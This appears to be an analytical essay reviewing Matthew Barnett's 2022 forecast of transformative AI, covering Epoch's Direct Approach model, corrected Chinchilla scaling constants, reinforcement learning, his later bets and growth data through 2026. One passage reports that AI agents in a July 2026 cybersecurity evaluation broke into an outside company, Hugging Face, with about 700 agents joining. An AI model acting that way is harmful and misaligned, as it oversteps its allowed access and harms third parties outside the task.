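| Epoch's default inputs, in a comparison with other forecasters | 2036 |
| The same model with inputs from AI experts | 2052 |
| The same model with inputs from superforecasters | 2065 |
| Epoch's interactive model, latest version | 2029 |

The comparison comes from *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which took some inputs from a forecasting tournament between AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. Evidently, they either did not believe that enough compute would produce TAI or had not worked out what their other answers implied.

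The latest median of 2029 comes with a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084. Epoch AI warned that these outputs were not the considered views of the model's developers. A reader of Barnett's post tried his central range in another model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, and got dates between 2029 and 2044, or between 2027 and 2033 with a more optimistic assumption about software progress. The 2037 median was therefore one of many results that the same reasoning could support. It gave Barnett a fair reason to abandon a forecast of 50 years or more, but not to favour any particular year in the 2030s.

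### Does lower loss mean better science?

The first weakness Barnett lists is the doubtful link between loss and ability. Loss is an average over every token, but a single wrong token can ruin an argument. One critic objected that humans predict tokens far worse than any GPT model, so a low loss could not indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that the method concerns how easily people can recognise machine text, not how well they predict tokens. That answers the objection but does not address the averaging problem. Another reader found that losses calculated from the scaling law correlated well with MMLU scores, which gives the link some support.

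A harder objection is that important new papers go beyond everything in the training text. A model might learn to produce convincing papers that only rearrange what is known. Barnett pointed out that GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems, but a poem is weak evidence that a model can make discoveries. He also said he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences. One reader proposed a better test of discovery, giving a model only what Newton knew and seeing whether it found the laws of motion.

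Readers also questioned whether a paper's length shows how much reasoning went into it. A physical law may fit on one line even though its discoverer had to keep a great deal in mind. Most science also requires experiments, and Barnett agreed that good reasoning alone might not have a large scientific or economic effect immediately.

The scaling law mostly describes web text and books. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and data was similar for computer code. That finding helps developers divide a training budget, but it does not show how quickly a model would close the gap with human scientists. Barnett said he had no scaling data on scientific work and would use it if someone produced it. One reader worried that developers had already trained on all the scientific papers they could get, in which case adding text on other subjects might lower the average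 loss without making a model better at science.

In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but he questioned its supporting assumptions. The mathematics treats language as ergodic, meaning roughly that one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole, and Sempere doubted that this holds for texts containing new discoveries. He also thought that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that real judges were more likely to misread some of the evidence. A model could also write almost perfectly but occasionally make a revealing mistake, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which is more accurate than calling it a forecast of when TAI will arrive.

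### Corrections to the scaling law

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), Barnett and his coauthors showed that the constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter was best, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the original paper's two other methods also gave about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 further worsened the fit.

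The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla's remainder falls from 0.247 to about 0.157, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 560 tokens to recognise its text as machine-written. The compute needed for a model's text to pass as human-written over a whole paper falls more than a hundredfold, to roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which supports earlier dates.

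It also shows that the data provide little support for an extrapolation this long. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, about twice the remainder of 0.016 that a paper-length imitation requires. Even if someone trained such a model, its measured loss could not show that it was close enough to the floor. Researchers are still studying the fitting problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the same widely used procedure for the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

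### Reinforcement learning

Developers have also moved away from the training the law describes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models on far more text because these models are cheaper to run.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the method. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have put much more effort into having language models attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, such as programs that pass their tests. This training can improve a model's mathematics or programming without making it better at imitating human text, and its writing may even become easier to tell from a human's. The Chinchilla law has no term for this training, or for the extra computation a model uses when it reasons at length before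 answering.

The argument for the upper bound still holds, since a perfect imitator of scientists could do science. But Barnett warned in 2023 that the true requirement could be far below the bound if there is a more efficient method than scaling up imitation. Epoch AI guessed that the bound was too high by no more than a few orders of magnitude and adjusted its model accordingly, lowering a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30. Reinforcement learning makes some such reduction more plausible, but the scaling law cannot be used to estimate its size. The gain from reinforcement learning is clearest where a computer can check the answer, which is harder to arrange for a long research project than for a mathematics problem.

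## How the forecast has fared, 2023 to December 2026

Barnett has restated the forecast several times since December 2022, and his date for 30% growth has hardly changed. In March 2023, around the time he conceded the 2026 bet, his median was still 2047 and his mode was about 2034. His other forecast from that time, that AI would score very highly on college exams by 2025, has come true. GPT-4's exam results in March 2023 suggest 2025 was too late a date.

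### Barnett's later bets and statements

In July 2023 Barnett bet the economist Bryan Caplan that gross world product would rise more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043 (Caplan, *Explosive Growth Bet*, 2023). If it does, Caplan pays Barnett whatever $2,000 of the S&P 500 index, bought in July 2023, is then worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of the same index. They bet in shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders for twice as much, which he can also win through a 30% jump in world energy consumption.

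At these odds, Barnett breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The skewed curve that illustrated his 2022 forecast gives about a 41% chance by the deadline, so he could take both bets without having changed his mind about 2047.

On an Epoch AI podcast in March 2025, Barnett compared timelines with Ege Erdil, then his colleague. Erdil had the longest timelines at the institute, and Barnett thought his own might be the shortest. Barnett expected economic growth above 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, and 30% growth in about 20 years or "maybe even slightly longer". That puts 30% growth in 2045 or a little later, almost the same as in his 2022 forecast. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the two did not settle whether they meant American or world growth.

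Barnett expected AI capable of producing such growth much earlier, in 10 to 15 years or perhaps sooner. But he was only 70–80% sure that even a cheap system as good as people at everything would produce that growth. If we take 75%, the overall chance of 30% growth reaches 50% only when the chance that the technology exists reaches about 67% (0.5 / 0.75). His median for growth is therefore roughly the year by which he was two-thirds sure the technology would exist, plus any time it would need to spread.

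*2025 in AI predictions* records that he did not expect US growth to pass 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, or labour force participation to fall by more than half by 2029. Yet he expected *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, to look about right "based on vibes" until around 2029. He therefore expected AI to seem transformative for several years while growth stayed far below his threshold.

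In 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil started Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Their announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, gives the goal as "the full automation of the economy". That January, Barnett had argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AI could leave people unable to live on what they earn. In *Life after work* (2025), the three founders call the automation of all human labour inevitable and expect most people to end up much better off, since they can also live on income from investments. Calling automation inevitable does not imply that it is near, and the podcast's figure remains Barnett's latest known median for 30% growth.

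### Four years without explosive growth

TAI, as the 2022 post defines it, has not arrived. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world economic growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, about a tenth of the post's threshold. Nothing else of comparable significance has happened.

It is too early to grade either 2035 or 2047, though the reasons Barnett gave are easier to check. On the same illustrative curve, the chance of TAI by the end of 2026 is less than 2%, so four years without it are almost no evidence against the forecast and move the median later by about five months. The chance by the end of 2034 is about 20%, so even reaching that date without TAI would be only mild evidence against the forecast.

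### How the reasons have held up

Barnett was right that long reasoning would not be a special obstacle. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One forecaster listed in *2025 in AI predictions* had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. The proof was published a little over eight months after that year ended.

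Programming has changed as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years, provided the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy and cheap to check. Most office work does not meet those conditions. In March 2025 Barnett complained that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, kept rereading the same page and could not work out which button led to the next one. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the most impressive results still come from mathematics and code.

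AI speeding up AI research now looks like the most underdeveloped point in the 2022 post. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

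Estimates of how much AI helps an individual researcher vary widely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put the speed-up in coding at about 2 times in 2026. He treated 1.04 times as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. Research as a whole speeds up by less than coding does. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the whole project goes a third faster.

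Erdil (2025) doubts that this process can keep accelerating by itself. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, and that experiments need computing power and data that extra AI researchers cannot supply. Many software improvements also seem to work only at large scale, so developers cannot find them with small experiments. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithmic progress would run at ten times its normal speed for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR's finding is compatible with this estimate, since a twofold acceleration is much less than a tenfold one and Anthropic's computing power was growing too.

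Barnett had come to take seriously the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on a single training run. Developers rarely publish such costs, and there is still no settled figure for the largest run, but a rough projection is possible. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that training compute was growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, not counting the growth from longer runs. Computing power per dollar improves by roughly 35% a year, according to the price trends that Erdil and Epoch AI use. Spending on the largest run would therefore grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year. Starting from the $61 million that Epoch AI's model assumes for 2023, it would reach $10 billion between about 2029 and 2032, just within ten years of Barnett's post.

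Total spending on AI is far larger, but it is weak evidence of what a single training run costs. Erdil estimated that companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024 alone, but those chips were for many training runs and for serving customers.

Regulation has so far caused much less delay than the 3 to 10 years Barnett allowed for. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. These laws mostly require documentation, testing and reports, and do not stop a company from training a larger model.

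Pressure for stronger measures is growing, even inside the industry. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement, "Pacing the frontier", in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop the tools for managing AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the signers in his newsletter as asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. The signers did not call for an immediate halt, and governments would still have to build the tools and agree to use them. But Barnett's range covers all the delay up to TAI, so most of that delay could still be to come.

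### Dangerous AI in an ordinary economy

Barnett's claim that AI could become very capable and dangerous well before economic growth reached 30% closely fits the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack was real, though far from a catastrophe, and it happened while the economy was growing at an ordinary rate.

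The American figures do show some change. Fortune (2026) reported Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4%. Employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the gains from AI were becoming visible, but one year is too short to separate AI from everything else that affects hiring. Machines have not replaced workers on a large scale either. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America.

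Even very optimistic predictions for the next few years are far below Barnett's threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) quotes Musk's guess that AI would double US growth in 2027, from about 2%, and calls the figure far above any mainstream forecast. In October 2026 Clark told the annual meeting of the IMF and World Bank about an Anthropic economic model in which US output rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this sounded "very outlandish", according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). That increase would require growth of about 10% a year for four years, a third of the rate in Barnett's definition, and only in the United States.

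### Did Barnett update too little?

People who think Barnett should have moved his forecast further can point out that AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and that many forecasters moved their dates again in 2026. A Redwood Research author reported almost doubling their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

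These dates are for different events, and the table gives each forecaster's definition.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, December 2022 | World output grows by more than 30% in a year, or something comparable happens | 2047 |
| Barnett, March 2025 | Growth of 30% a year | About 2045 or slightly later |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
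| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |

Kokotajlo's second forecast and Ord's both come from Ord's essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 and Barnett's of 2047 could both be right if expert-level AI arrives soon but takes many years to change the economy. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions both have long tails. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that expert-level AI arrives after 2050, and Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

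Revenue is better evidence on growth than benchmark scores, because it measures what people will pay for. Erdil said on the podcast that he had once expected the leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue. By March 2025 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, and he considered the earlier forecast his most informative mistake. Revenue growth has reportedly sped up since then, and Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026.

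Erdil's own timelines have shortened considerably as a result. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, while Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's 4. On the podcast he gave about 30 years for a similar milestone, and in his essay a month later he gave about 20. Barnett asked him why he did not "update all the way", since someone who expects to keep moving in one direction should make the whole move at once. Erdil replied that he had not updated often enough to show a bias. The same question hardly applies to Barnett's growth forecast, which he changed once, by a large amount, and then left alone. The reader who predicted in 2022 that Barnett would move the median forward by at least another five years within a year was wrong.

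### Or will the economy take decades?

Erdil's 2025 essay makes the most detailed case for slow progress. It starts from the roughly $7.4 trillion a year that people in the United States earn for work they can do remotely. Extending this to the whole world, and adjusting for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, gives about $20 trillion. Erdil treats that as the revenue AI would have to earn to take over remote work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing as fast as it had been.

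Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his middle forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. For example, if the first of seven doublings takes one year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last, all seven take about 26 years. So a modest slowdown can turn a forecast of less than a decade into one of several decades. Erdil still gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

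Erdil reached a similar date by comparing the computing power of AI chips with that of human brains. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, all the brains in the world perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21, or roughly 1/2,500 of that. He thought AI would need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, because AI loses much of its advantage in speed and cost on ordinary tasks that evolution has prepared humans to do well.

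With more recent data, this argument gives an earlier date. 80,000 Hours reports that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. A 2,500-fold increase takes a little over eleven doublings, so at that pace capacity would match that of all human brains around the middle of 2031. Investment may well slow before then, as Erdil expected, but anyone who accepts his comparison now has to explain why it will slow soon.

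Economists have a different argument for late growth, one that allows for very rapid progress in AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, citing the Navier–Stokes solution as evidence. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They add that Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Moll has staked $40,000 on this view against MacAskill in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

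Other forecasters broadly agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%, slightly above official and private forecasts of about 2%. Some of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

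Caplan's version of the argument, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, is mainly political. He asks how output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. The bet requires only 30% growth, but permits would be an obstacle to that too. Barnett answers that companies can make chips and copy software far faster than people can raise children, so the AI workforce could grow very quickly and improve itself as it grew. One of Caplan's readers added that countries that held back might lose out to those that didn't.

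*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, found most objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of it. Its open questions include how strictly governments will regulate, how much physical bottlenecks will matter and how fast automation can happen. Opinion has not converged since. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found that forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

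The progress of 2026 is evidence against Erdil's dates for the technology, but much weaker evidence against Moll and Imas's argument, because they already assume that progress. Barnett's 2047 date has always depended on a similar gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. Someone who now expects the technology ten years earlier than Barnett did should also expect 30% growth sooner, but by less than ten years if permitting, factory construction and slow adoption account for much of the delay.
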